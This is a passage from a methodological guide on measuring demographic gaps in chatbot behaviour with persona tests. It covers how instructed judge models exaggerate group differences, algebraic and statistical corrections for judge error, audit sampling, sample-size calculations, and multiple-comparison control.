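The instruction made models less similar to some of the groups it was meant to represent. When told to rate as a Black person, instruction-trained models became less similar to Black raters by 0.033 on average, and by 0.074 on offensiveness. The largest drop, 0.087, was for Black women on offensiveness. Similarity to White raters and to men rose slightly overall.

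The table shows what went wrong on offensiveness. The first column shows how far each group's average rating was from the average of all raters, on a scale from 0 to 1. The second shows how far the instruction moved the models' ratings.

| Group | Actual difference between people | Shift in instruction-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
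| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |

Black raters found the comments somewhat more offensive than average, but the models' ratings exaggerated the difference by about half. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet the models' ratings rose well above average when the models were told to rate as women. Occhipinti and colleagues interpret this as a stereotype about which groups take offense. The pattern resembles the exaggerated group differences that Chen and colleagues found in simulated survey answers.

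On politeness, the instruction did not make the models' ratings less similar to those of any minority group, though this was mainly because it corrected the models' general tendency to rate the emails as less polite than people did. Versions of the models without instruction training became more similar to every group, but testers rarely use such models as judges. The human figures are also noisy, because each text had only about six ratings and a single group often contributed just one or two.

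This kind of instruction is especially risky in a persona test because it changes the judge along with the group. If the judge rates the focal group's conversations as a Black woman and the reference group's as a White man, it scores the two groups by different standards. A judge that predicts Black women will take offense more easily would give the same reply a lower score in the focal group's conversations, and the tester would mistake that difference for a gap in the chatbot's behavior.

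## How judge error changes a measured gap, and how to correct it

A tester who knows how often the judge errs in each group can calculate the effect on the gap with simple arithmetic. Measuring those error rates requires human labels, and the corrections below differ mainly in how many labels they need and what they assume about those labels.

### The signed-error identity

Suppose the judge marks each response as either acceptable or a failure. For one group, let p be the true failure rate. Let f be the false-positive rate, the share of acceptable responses that the judge marks as failures, and m the miss rate, the share of failures that it marks as acceptable. The measured failure rate combines the failures the judge catches with the acceptable responses it flags by mistake:

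measured rate = (1 − m)p + f(1 − p)

Subtracting the true rate p leaves the judge's signed error in that group:

signed error = f(1 − p) − mp

Each group's measured rate is its true rate plus its signed error, so:

measured gap − true gap = focal group's signed error − reference group's signed error

*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) applies this identity to language-model judges and traces it to epidemiological work from the 1950s. In the example below, the chatbot fails 10% of the time with each group, the judge misses 10% of those failures, and only the judge's false-positive rate differs between the groups.

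| | Reference group | Focal group |
|---|---|---|
| True failures | 100 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 |
| Failures the judge catches | 90 | 90 |
| Acceptable responses it flags | 45 of 900 (5%) | 135 of 900 (15%) |
| Measured failure rate | 13.5% | 22.5% |
| Signed error | +3.5 points | +12.5 points |

The test shows a 9-point gap even though the chatbot treats the groups identically. The judge is right about 1,800 of the 2,000 responses, so a tester who checked only its overall accuracy would find a respectable 90%.

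When failures are rare, false positives affect the measured gap more than misses do, because the judge has many more acceptable responses to misclassify. At a true failure rate of 10%, one extra point on the focal group's false-positive rate adds 0.9 points to the gap, while one extra point on its miss rate subtracts only 0.1. But a large difference in miss rates can still hide a real gap. If the chatbot fails 20% of the time with the focal group, and the judge misses half of those failures and has a 5% false-positive rate, the group's measured failure rate is 14%, and a real gap of 10 points shrinks to half a point. If the judge missed 60% of the failures, the focal group would appear to get better treatment than the reference group.

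Equal error rates don't guarantee a correct gap either. If f and m are the same in both groups, the identity reduces to:

measured gap = (1 − f − m) × true gap

Suppose the true failure rates are 10% and 30%, and the judge has a 10% false-positive rate and a 10% miss rate in both groups. The measured failure rates are then 18% and 34%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 16. If the judge instead had a 20% false-positive rate and a 30% miss rate in both groups, the measured gap would be 10 points, half the true gap.

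The identity also holds for scores on a scale. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) gives the example of a model that scores one group δ/2 too high and an equally large group δ/2 too low. Its errors average zero overall, but the estimated difference between the groups is off by δ. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) adds that each model has its own pattern of errors, so the estimate also depends on which model the researcher chooses as judge.

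### A high accuracy score and a misleading comparison

Crayton's study shows how this can happen with a judge that looks reliable. Six models answered 180 questions about cities, films and scientists that do not exist, under six prompt conditions. An automatic scorer flagged responses that it judged to make unsupported claims about the invented subject, using fixed rules and sending ambiguous responses to a language model. On a balanced sample of 288 responses, its F1 score was 0.916. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of responses making unsupported claims that are flagged, and a perfect score is 1. Yet the scorer's false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across the prompt conditions.

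Those two rates come from 1 of 38 responses and 7 of 21, and a statistical test could not rule out that all six conditions had the same rate. The better evidence comes from 300 matched cases, in which the same model answered the same question under several follow-up prompts. The table compares the scorer's result with a reference rater's, in percentage points.

| Comparison | Scorer | Reference rater (95% interval) |
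|---|---|---|
| Expressing confidence in the model's knowledge, against a neutral request to reconsider | +9.3 | +2.3 (−3.2 to +7.8) |
| Also insisting that the subject exists and asking for an unhedged answer, against the neutral request | +11.3 | +7.0 (+2.1 to +11.8) |
| The same insistent prompt, against telling the model to assume that the subject exists | −16.3 | −16.7 (−22.3 to −11.1) |

The scorer overstated the first difference by 7 points, enough to make an uncertain result look like a major finding, but measured the third almost exactly. A judge can therefore be adequate for one comparison and misleading for another within the same test.

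The conditions were kinds of conversational pressure, not demographic groups, so these figures do not measure how much a judge's errors vary with the user's race or gender. The reference rater was another language model, Mistral Large 3, and no person labeled any responses. A second model agreed with it on the first comparison but put the second comparison at 10.7 points, close to the scorer's original figure. The algebra still applies to persona tests because it requires only two sets of responses and a true label for each response.

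Crayton also points out that a scorer combining rules and a judge can create a false gap between groups, even if neither part treats them differently, when it sends a larger share of one group's responses to the judge. Suppose the rules overstate failures by one point and the judge by nine. If the scorer sends 20% of the reference group's responses to the judge and 50% of the focal group's, it overstates failures by 2.6 points for the reference group and 5 for the focal group, a false gap of 2.4 points. This could easily happen if keyword rules fail more often on a dialect.

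### The Rogan-Gladen correction

In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It solves the equation for the measured rate to recover the true one:

corrected rate = (measured rate − f) / (1 − f − m)

The denominator is Youden's J, a measure of the judge's quality. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. To correct a subgroup gap, the tester:

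1. draws a sample of responses from each group and has people label them;
2. estimates f from the responses people call acceptable and m from those they call failures, separately for each group;
3. applies the formula to the judge's measured rate in each group;
4. subtracts one corrected rate from the other.

In the worked case, this recovers the true rates and the gap disappears:

- reference group: (0.135 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05 − 0.10) = 0.085 / 0.85 = 10%
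- focal group: (0.225 − 0.15) / (1 − 0.15 − 0.10) = 0.075 / 0.75 = 10%

Estimating the error rates by group is essential. A tester who pooled the labels across groups would find a false-positive rate of 10% and a miss rate of 10%, which would give corrected failure rates of 4.4% and 15.6%. The correction would widen a nonexistent gap from 9 points to more than 11.

The method assumes that, within each group, the judge makes errors at the same rates in the labeled sample as in the full test. The share of failures can differ between the two. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) see this as the method's main advantage, because testers often label a set of examples once and reuse it on new data. The assumption can fail if the labeled failures are blatant and those in the test are subtle, since the judge will then miss a larger share of failures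 than the sample suggests.

The number of human labels needed depends on the judge. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the judge correctly identifies 90% of positive cases and 70% of negative ones, and reports a positive rate of 30%. About 200 human labels, split evenly between positive and negative cases, give a 95% interval less than ten points wide for a single group's rate, assuming the judge has scored an unlimited number of responses. Estimating a gap requires a sample like this from each group, and if both rates are equally uncertain, the interval for the gap is about 40% wider than for either rate.

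A poor judge makes the correction unstable, because dividing by a small J magnifies every error in the estimates. The corrected rate can also be negative, which can easily happen when serious failures are rare. For example, if the judge flags 4% of responses as failures and the false-positive rate estimated from the labeled sample is 5%, the numerator is below zero.

Crayton tried the correction on the second comparison in the table above, with 48 labeled responses per condition. The difference fell from 11.3 points to 3.2, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7. The data were compatible with a large effect in either direction, and Crayton concluded that the corrected figure could not replace direct labels on the matched cases.

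### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference corrects the average directly, without estimating f and m:

corrected average = judge's average over all responses + average of (human label − judge's label) in the labeled sample

In the worked case, the judge's labels average 3.5 points too high in the reference group and 12.5 points too high in the focal group. Subtracting these errors from the measured rates of 13.5% and 22.5% gives 10% for both groups. The method works for graded scores as well as pass/fail labels.

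A refined version, PPI++, decides how much to rely on the judge:

corrected average = human average in the sample + λ × (judge's average over all responses − judge's average in the sample)

The weight λ is chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the judge is nearly useless, λ is close to zero and the result is close to the average of the human labels alone. The Rogan-Gladen correction does not fall back on the human labels in this way when the judge is poor.

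The methods need considerably different numbers of labels. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) derive the variance of each in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. For the worked case, their formulas give the following label counts for a 95% margin of error of three points on the gap, if the judge has scored a very large number of responses.

| Method | Human labels per group |
|---|---|
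| Human labels alone | about 770 |
| Rogan-Gladen | about 1,240 |
| Prediction-powered inference | about 780 |
| PPI++ | about 440 |

With this judge, the Rogan-Gladen correction is less precise than using the human labels alone, and basic prediction-powered inference does no better than the human labels alone. Only PPI++ reduces the number of human labels needed. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives the rule of thumb that this number falls by a fraction of about R², the squared correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. Here R² is 0.56 in the reference group and 0.29 in the focal group, so the judge saves a smaller share of labels in the focal group, where it makes more mistakes.

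The ranking is similar on real data. Chen, Lu and colleagues corrected a judge using a random 10% of human votes on which of two chatbots had given the better answer. This sample had about 40 to 50 votes per pair of chatbots. The Rogan-Gladen intervals for the win rate were 76 to 96 points wide, out of a possible 100, while the PPI++ intervals were 27 to 30 points wide.

Even PPI++ can make an estimate worse if the judge is poor and there are few human labels. *No Free Lunch* (2025) gives a rough minimum for the correlation between judge and human labels, 1/√(n/2 − 2), where n is the number of human labels. The correlation has to exceed about 0.35 with 20 labels and about 0.10 with 200.

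When the tester compares responses to the same prompt under two personas, the saving in human labels depends instead on the correlation between the judge's difference in ratings and the human difference, according to Chen, Guo and Li. A judge may be good at telling a dangerous answer from a safe one but poor at ranking two nearly identical answers. Such a judge will save few labels, even if it agrees closely with people on individual responses.

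The main assumption is that the labeled responses are a random sample from the test. Suppose a tester wants to see more failures and builds a labeled sample in which half the responses from each group are failures. The judge's average error in that sample is −2.5 points for the reference group and +2.5 for the focal group. Subtracting these errors gives corrected rates of 16% and 20%, which leaves a false gap of four points. Rogan-Gladen would return 10% for both groups from the same sample, because oversampling failures does not change f or m.

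Prediction-powered inference also does not help when people have already labeled every response in the comparison. Crayton did not use it on the 300 matched cases because the reference rater had labeled them all.

### Calibration by group

Calibration replaces each judge score with the average human score for responses that received it. Suppose the judge gives 60 to some responses from each group, and people rate those responses 60 on average for the reference group and 70 for the focal group. A single conversion would turn both groups' scores into about 65 and erase the ten-point difference, which separate conversions would preserve.

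Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, fit such a conversion to a small labeled sample and apply it to the remaining responses. They also let it depend on response length, because judges tend to favor long answers. A tester could include the user's group in the same way. In their comparison on 9,999 pairs of chatbot answers, the 95% margin of error was 1.5 points with calibration and 13.5 with Rogan-Gladen, partly because Rogan-Gladen required reducing the judge's scores to two categories. But when they deliberately gave the labeled sample a different share of positive cases than the test set had, calibration was off by 14 points, while Rogan-Gladen stayed within one point.

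Multicalibration extends the idea to many overlapping groups. It requires the judge's confidence to match the human labels on average within every group, at every level of confidence. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) applies it to judges that choose between two answers. The method can find some biases from patterns in the text, without a list of groups, but naming the groups reduced the remaining error for every bias tested. On a large set of user votes, for example, naming the groups reduced the error linked to answer order from 3.7% to 2.5%.

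The groups in that study were defined by the answers' order, length and model family, so the method remains untested on demographic groups. It also needs many labels. On the smallest dataset, with 709 comparisons, the measured error linked to order was still 12.5% after the groups were named, although some of that is sampling noise. The researchers warn that the guarantees weaken for rare groups and may not cover groups missing from the labeled data. This is a problem for persona tests, which often focus on small subgroups.

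### Sharing one calibration set

Labeling a separate sample for every group takes a lot of work, so a tester may want to estimate the judge's error rates once and reuse them. Lee and colleagues show that this is valid for the Rogan-Gladen correction if the judge's verdict depends only on whether the response is truly a failure. In a persona test, the tester would have to assume that the judge has the same error rates for every group, which is what is in doubt.

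With shared error rates, the two false-positive terms cancel when the tester subtracts one corrected rate from the other:

corrected gap = measured gap / J

J is between 0 and 1 for any useful but imperfect judge, so a shared correction enlarges the measured gap without changing its direction. It therefore can't remove a false gap.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this problem in a comparison of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on multiple-choice questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate in biology. The table shows the estimates with Mistral Large as the judge.

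| Method | Gemma minus Qwen, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected judge | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate calibration | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate calibration | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's. Dividing the uncorrected difference of −12.7 by 0.38 gives the shared estimate of about −33, which has the wrong sign despite high apparent confidence. Separate calibration avoids that mistake, but its interval is too wide to be useful. The PPI++ estimate has the right sign but overstates the difference, and its interval excludes the true value.

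Fiedler recommends reporting J for each condition and the difference in J between them, with intervals. A clear difference, as in biology, rules out using a shared correction, but a shared correction can still be wrong when there is no clear difference. In math, the interval for the difference in J included zero and the two models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction produced a significant deficit of 8.9 points for Gemma.

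Landesberg and Narayan propose a more direct check. The tester collects human scores for 50 to 200 responses in each new condition, which they say could be a subgroup, and tests whether those scores differ on average from the calibrated judge's. They calibrated a judge on one chatbot and tested it on four others, using GPT-5's scores in place of human ones. The calibration held for three of them, but it overstated the quality of the fourth, which was instructed to be unhelpful, by 31 points on a 100-point scale.

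A check of this size can detect a 31-point error but not the smaller errors that matter for most subgroup claims. In the worked case, 100 labels from the focal group would give an estimate of the judge's signed error with a margin of about seven points, so a judge that was five points too strict toward that group would usually pass the check.

### Sampling the audit

A label audit for a subgroup gap has to cover both groups, and within each group it has to include responses the judge passed as well as those it flagged, because checking only flagged responses can't reveal misses. *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) gives an example from 35,618 job postings that a language model had labeled as remote or not. The model almost never called an on-site job remote, so a check of the postings it labeled remote would have found it highly precise. But it missed 55% of the remote jobs, and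 those it missed paid better than those it caught, so the estimated pay gap between remote and on-site jobs was nearly 40% too small. The size of that bias doesn't carry over to persona tests, because the model's label defined the groups in that study and is the outcome in a persona test, but checking only one kind of verdict can hide errors in both.

The tester can sample flagged responses more heavily, as long as each response's chance of selection is known. Take the focal group in the worked case, with 225 flagged responses and 775 passed ones, and suppose people label 100 of each. They find 40 failures among the flagged responses and one among the passed ones. Each flagged response in the sample stands for 2.25 responses in the test, and each passed one for 7.75:

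40 × 2.25 + 1 × 7.75 = 97.75 failures, or about 9.8% of 1,000

Without the weights, the failure rate would appear to be 41 out of 200, or 20.5%. If the one failure people found among the passed responses had been labeled a pass, the estimated miss rate would have been zero instead of 8%. In Farahat's audit, one reading could represent 300 postings, so most of the uncertainty came from the largest set of unflagged postings. Labeling more of the passed responses, especially in the kinds of scenario where failures are most likely, makes the estimate depend less on any one label.

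A sample of difficult cases helps show how a judge fails, but the tester should keep it separate from the balanced sample. In Crayton's neutral condition, 67% of the scorer's flags were correct in a sample weighted toward hard cases, compared with 96% in the balanced sample. Both figures are valid for their own samples, but only the balanced one applies to the comparison the study reports.

Human labelers should not see the judge's verdict, the expected result or, when it doesn't affect the right answer, the user's group. Farahat found that the slope between salary and a person's labeling of jobs as remote was about three times as steep when the person could see the salary as when it was hidden, though the difference was not conclusive. Hiding the group doesn't remove every bias from the human labels, and any bias that remains passes through each of the corrections above into the corrected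 gap.

Matched cases make the audit more efficient. In a fixed-prompt test, people label the responses to the same prompt under both personas. The tester then calculates the gap twice, once from the judge's labels and once from the human labels, and the difference between the two gaps directly estimates the false gap. With simulated users the messages differ, so the closest equivalent is to match conversations on scenario and level of risk. In both cases, the interval around the estimate has to account for several responses sharing a prompt or persona.

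With 300 matched pairs, the 9-point false gap in the worked case would have a margin of error of about five points if the judge's errors on the two responses were unrelated, so the gap would be detectable. Measuring the judge's error rates can take more labels. Crayton estimates that detecting a ten-point difference in false-positive rates, when the rates are around 20–30%, takes about 292 acceptable responses per condition. Crayton therefore suggests starting with a matched audit to see whether the gap keeps its direction, and paying for further calibration labels only if a correction is still needed.

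## Sampling error, unstable gaps and many comparisons

Even with a perfect judge, a subgroup gap can arise by chance because each test samples only a few of the possible personas, prompts and conversations. The size of this sampling error depends on what the claim is meant to cover.

### What the tester has to sample

A claim such as "this chatbot gives older women worse advice" covers many women, questions and possible answers, so the test needs several examples of each:

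- personas, because one woman's job, health and way of writing are not typical of the group;
- cues, because a name and a stated label can give different results;
- items, because a gap on one prompt may be absent on the next;
- runs, because the chatbot can answer the same message differently each time;
- model versions, if the claim is about a product and not a single release.

A few examples are not enough, as research on names shows. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that every model tested favored popular names and names associated with women, older people and White people, but that which of these influences was strongest varied by model.

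*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as report AI 800-3, draws a related distinction. Benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy is performance on all similar questions. Generalized accuracy is less certain because a different sample of questions would have given a different result. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Similarly, a tester can measure very precisely how a chatbot treats ten personas and still know little about how it treats the groups they represent.

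Spreading a fixed number of responses over more conditions can greatly reduce an audit's error. Gan, Dong and Li (2026), in *BiAxisBias*, had eight models respond to 200 statements of stereotypes under hundreds of differently worded instructions. They simulated audits with 200 responses per model. Audits that used one instruction throughout missed the overall bias score by 10.6 points on average, while audits that drew instructions and statements at random missed it by 1.9. The overall score was an average over the researchers' own instructions, so these errors don't measure how far an audit's score would be from the bias in real use.

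Repeating the same call usually does the least to reduce error. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, scored 141 chatbot responses for safety with three judges, five wordings of the judge's prompt and eight repeats. Differences involving the judges accounted for 73% of the variance of the average score, and noise between repeats for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three wordings would roughly halve the standard error, with nine times as many calls as a single judge and wording. The full design would take 120 times as many calls as a single judge and wording, and would reduce the standard error by only another 5%. These figures are for an average score. A judge's general strictness cancels out when one group's score is subtracted from another's, so the judges would probably account for a smaller share of the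 variance of a gap.

### A thousand runs of one persona

As in the earlier DIF example, repeated conversations with one persona provide less information than conversations with new personas. With n conversations in total, m per persona and a correlation of ρ between conversations with the same persona, the equivalent number of independent conversations is:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The table shows what 1,000 conversations are worth when ρ is 0.1.

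| Personas | Conversations per persona | Equivalent independent conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 10 | 526 |
| 20 | 50 | 169 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 10 |

More runs of the single persona would never be worth more than ten independent conversations. You also can't detect this problem from the data, because measuring how personas differ requires more than one. If the chatbot fails in 10% of conversations, the usual formula gives a standard error of 0.9 percentage points for the 1,000 runs, but the standard error is about 9.5 points when the 10% is used as an estimate for the whole group.

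Asking each question more than once reduces the noise from randomness in the model's answers. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives an example where questions vary widely in difficulty. In it, collecting two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and collecting four cuts it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds.

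### How many conversations a three-point gap needs

Suppose a chatbot fails in 10% of conversations with the reference group and 13% with the focal group. A tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power) with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. The number of independent conversations needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.13 × 0.87 + 0.10 × 0.90) / 0.03² ≈ 1,770

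The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Because the formula squares the gap, detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many conversations.

With 20 conversations per persona and a correlation of 0.1, the tester must multiply the required sample size by 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, which gives about 5,100 conversations per group, from roughly 257 personas. With five conversations per persona, about 2,500 conversations per group would be enough, but they would have to come from nearly 500 personas.

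Current tests are much smaller. If VERA-MH's 100 personas were half women and half men, and each had 20 conversations, the test would have 80% power to detect a gap only if it were about seven percentage points or larger. This assumes the same correlation and a 10% failure rate in the reference group.

### Pairing, clustering and mixed models

In a fixed-prompt test, the tester can put every prompt to the model under both personas and analyze the differences. A hard prompt tends to cause failures under both personas, so most of the variation in difficulty cancels:

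variance of the gap = (variance in group A + variance in group B − 2 × covariance) / number of prompts

If 8% of prompts fail under both personas, 5% only under the focal one and 2% only under the reference one, the failure rates are again 13% and 10%. But 80% power then requires only about 600 prompts, instead of 1,770 per group.

Using identical items also prevents one group from getting weaker items than another. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, had five models judge job, loan and emergency-care applications that differed only in the applicant's name. In one side test of new wordings, their schedule accidentally paired Black names with weaker job applications. Under one wording, this produced an apparent penalty of 0.32 points on a five-point scale. The penalty shrank to 0.01 when they compared the effect of the wording on the same applications.

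Prompts often come in families, such as ten versions of one scenario, and responses within a family resemble each other. Clustered standard errors allow for this. The analyst subtracts the overall average from each score, adds up the deviations within each family, and squares those totals:

clustered variance = Σ (sum of deviations in the family)² / n²

If the scores in a family are all high or all low, their deviations add up instead of canceling, and the standard error grows. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. For a paired test, the same formula applies to the differences between personas.

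Persona tests usually have two kinds of cluster at once, since many personas meet the same scenarios. A generalized linear mixed model, the method that Keller and colleagues recommend evaluators consider, can handle both:

logit P(failure) = β₀ + β₁ × group + persona effect + item effect + item-by-group effect

The model treats the last three terms as random draws and estimates how much each varies. β₁ is the gap in logits, and the item-by-group effect lets that gap vary across items. Leaving that effect out can make the interval too narrow for a claim about new items. Keller and colleagues fitted mixed models to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. Their estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to simple averages and had narrower intervals, but the method requires more assumptions about the data.

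The estimated variances also help the tester decide whether to add items or runs. The tester needs more items if results vary mainly between items, and more runs will help if results vary mainly between runs of the same item. But a mixed model can't make up for a shortage of names or personas. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's analyses, the model attributed variation to individual names, which overlap completely with race, and returned an interval five times as wide as the one from a sample a quarter of the size. They switched to a simpler model with clustered errors.

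### Rankings that change with the set-up

Guerra-Solano and Li (2026), in *Persona Non Grata*, tested how far small choices by the tester affect which persona seems to do worst. They told five small open models to adopt each of 41 personas, such as "a woman", "a Hispanic person" or "a lawyer", and gave them 5,013 multiple-choice questions. They repeated this in 48 set-ups, combining four ways of stating the persona, four ways of asking the question and three temperatures (a setting for how random the answers are). They measured three kinds of instability:

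- accuracy: the average difference in a persona's accuracy between two set-ups;
- ranking: how much a persona's rank varies across set-ups, with more weight on set-ups where the personas' accuracies are further apart;
- questions: among the questions a persona gets right in at least one set-up, the share it does not get right in all of them.

| Model | Accuracy, in points | Ranking score | Questions |
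|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.7 | 18.8 | 99.96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.0 | 5.8 | 78% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 6.6 | 14.3 | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.0 | 4.5 | 58% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1.6 | 4.8 | 53% |

The wording of the question mattered most and temperature generally least. Guerra-Solano and Li then compared two set-ups. The stable one used a bare persona and requested only the answer, while the unstable one told the model to adopt the identity and explain its reasoning. The best and worst personas differed between the two. Guerra-Solano and Li warn that with this much instability, differences between personas can't show that a model is biased in a specific way.

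Their measures overstate the effect of the set-up itself. Each model ran each combination of persona and set-up only once, so the results don't show how much the ranking would change in an exact repeat. When dozens of personas have nearly equal accuracy, a few different answers can reorder them. The third measure also grows with the number of set-ups, since a persona with an independent 95% chance of answering a question correctly in each set-up has only about a 9% chance of doing so in all 48. With 12 set-ups instead of 48, this measure fell from 53% to 32% for Qwen2.5 14B.

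Gan and colleagues did include exact repeats. Models changed their verdict on 10.5% of statements across three wordings of the same question, and on 6.3% across three identical calls. Rewording therefore has an effect, but more than half of the apparent instability occurs without it.

*Persona Non Grata* had models play the personas themselves, so its results are weak evidence of how chatbots treat users from those groups. A tester can apply the same check to user profiles by repeating the test under several reasonable set-ups and seeing whether the same group fares worse each time.

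### Why small groups look worst

Small groups have the noisiest averages, so they tend to appear at the extremes even when they don't really differ from other groups. Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, encountered this when they compared eight models' simulated survey answers with those of real Americans. Their profiles combined up to three features, such as race, party and religion, and the comparison included every real group with at least 20 respondents.

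Sampling noise increases the total variation distance between simulated and real answers, so even a perfect simulation would appear wrong when compared with a small sample of real answers. Rare combinations of traits at first looked hardest to simulate. The distance for Republican atheists, for example, was 0.277, but their real answers came from a small sample.

To estimate this noise, Rennard and Xypolopoulos split each group's respondents at random into two halves and measured the distance between them. This distance averaged 0.079 for groups defined by one feature and 0.147 for those defined by three. They attributed 0.099 of the distance for Republican atheists to sampling noise and 0.178 to the model. The model's share was smaller than the error for a typical profile. These shares are approximate because total variation distances do not subtract exactly, but the pattern also disappeared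 without subtraction when they looked only at groups of at least 100 people.

*From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) reports the opposite for GPT-OSS 120B. The model's predictions of how people would rate content became less accurate as groups became more specific and, generally, as they became rarer. Those groups also have fewer raters, so the comparison needs the same correction before anyone can conclude from it that rare groups are harder to predict.

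Rennard and Xypolopoulos also found a fault that larger samples would not remove. In 75–81% of comparisons, the model's error for a persona with two features was closer to its error for one of those features than to the sum of its errors for both. The figure for GPT-4o-mini was 78%, while the expected figure was 40% for a model that combined the features perfectly and 84% for one that ignored one of them. The models ignored race and religion more often than the real data justified. A simulated Black Republican may therefore behave much like a simulated Republican, and a tester could run thousands of conversations with that persona without learning about Black Republicans.

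A subgroup result can be based on very little data. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 2 13B and Qwen3 4B on 31 questions from the World Values Survey, with and without a description of a real US respondent. The description made no significant difference overall, and the largest shifts tended to occur in small groups. Qwen3's agreement with the four farm owners rose from 33.6% to 39.5%, while its agreement with the 1,176 full-time workers rose only from 39.4% to 39.6%. The farm owners gave at most 124 answers, so the six-point rise amounts to about seven answers. Each model answered once per person and question, so the study can't separate an effect of the description from random variation.

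### Eight groups and 280 tests

Dividing the results into more groups and categories also produces more false alarms. Eight groups can be paired in 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 ways, so comparing every pair on ten categories of harm requires 280 tests. At the 5% level, about 14 of them would be significant by chance even if the chatbot treated all the groups identically.

The largest gaps would also look serious. If the true failure rate were 10% everywhere and each group had 1,770 conversations in each category, the largest of the 280 gaps would typically be about three percentage points, the same size as the real gap in the sample-size example.

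The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 280 tests, each gap has to reach a p-value of 0.05/280 = 0.00018, where the p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if the groups did not differ. This keeps the risk of any false alarm below 5%, but detecting a three-point gap with 80% power then takes about 4,750 independent conversations per group instead of 1,770.

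False-discovery control is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported gaps instead of the chance of any. The usual method is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the first with 1 × 0.05/280, the second with 2 × 0.05/280, and so on.
3. Find the last p-value that is no larger than its limit, and report that gap and all those before it.

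Suppose the smallest p-values are 0.0001, 0.0003, 0.0005 and 0.002. Their limits are 0.00018, 0.00036, 0.00054 and 0.00071, so only the first three pass. If no later p-value meets its limit, the tester reports three gaps. Bonferroni would have kept only the first. Vohra and Ravikiran applied this procedure to 36 planned comparisons, and none remained significant.

Either correction works only if it counts every test the tester ran. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, therefore corrects over all pairwise comparisons, not just the ones a user wants to report. Declaring the comparisons in advance makes the count credible and can reduce it. A tester who commits to comparing seven groups with one reference group on a single overall harm score has seven tests instead of 280. The other comparisons can still suggest hypotheses to test on new data. *What Current AI Benchmarks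 Leave Unmeasured* (2026), for example, corrects its main tests together and labels the rest exploratory.

### Partial pooling

Corrections for multiple tests determine which gaps to report but leave their sizes unchanged, and a gap that stands out among many is usually an overestimate. Partial pooling addresses this by moving each group's estimate toward the average of all the groups, with the noisiest estimates moving furthest:

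pooled gap = w × group's own gap + (1 − w) × average gap, where w = τ² / (τ² + SE²)

τ is the standard deviation of the true gaps across groups, and SE is the standard error of the group's own gap. Suppose τ is 2 points and the average gap is 1 point. A small group has a measured gap of 9 points with a standard error of 4, so w is 0.2 and the pooled gap is 2.6. A large group has a measured gap of 5 points with a standard error of 1, so w is 0.8 and the pooled gap is 4.2. The large group now has the bigger estimated gap.

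A mixed model with a random effect for each group does this automatically. Rennard and Xypolopoulos call a related method, multilevel regression and poststratification, the standard for estimating opinion in small groups. It uses data from larger groups that share a feature with the small group. They found that real groups' opinions are close enough to the sum of the effects of their separate features to support this approach.

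The drawback is that pooling also pulls the estimated gap toward the average for a small group that the chatbot really treats much worse. The tester should therefore also report the unpooled gap with its interval, and collect more data on any small group with a large gap.

### When a gap is not significant

A non-significant gap means the data are compatible with no difference, but they may also be compatible with a large one. If a chatbot fails in 13% of 300 independent conversations with one group and 10% of 300 with another, the 95% interval for the gap runs from −2 to +8 percentage points. Reporting this as equal treatment would ignore a possible eight-point disparity.

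In an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that the gap is large enough to matter. The tester states a margin beforehand, the smallest gap that would matter, and then tests whether the data rule out gaps that large in both directions. The standard version uses two one-sided tests at the 5% level, which is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. If the tester has corrected the scores for judge error, the interval must include the uncertainty of that correction.

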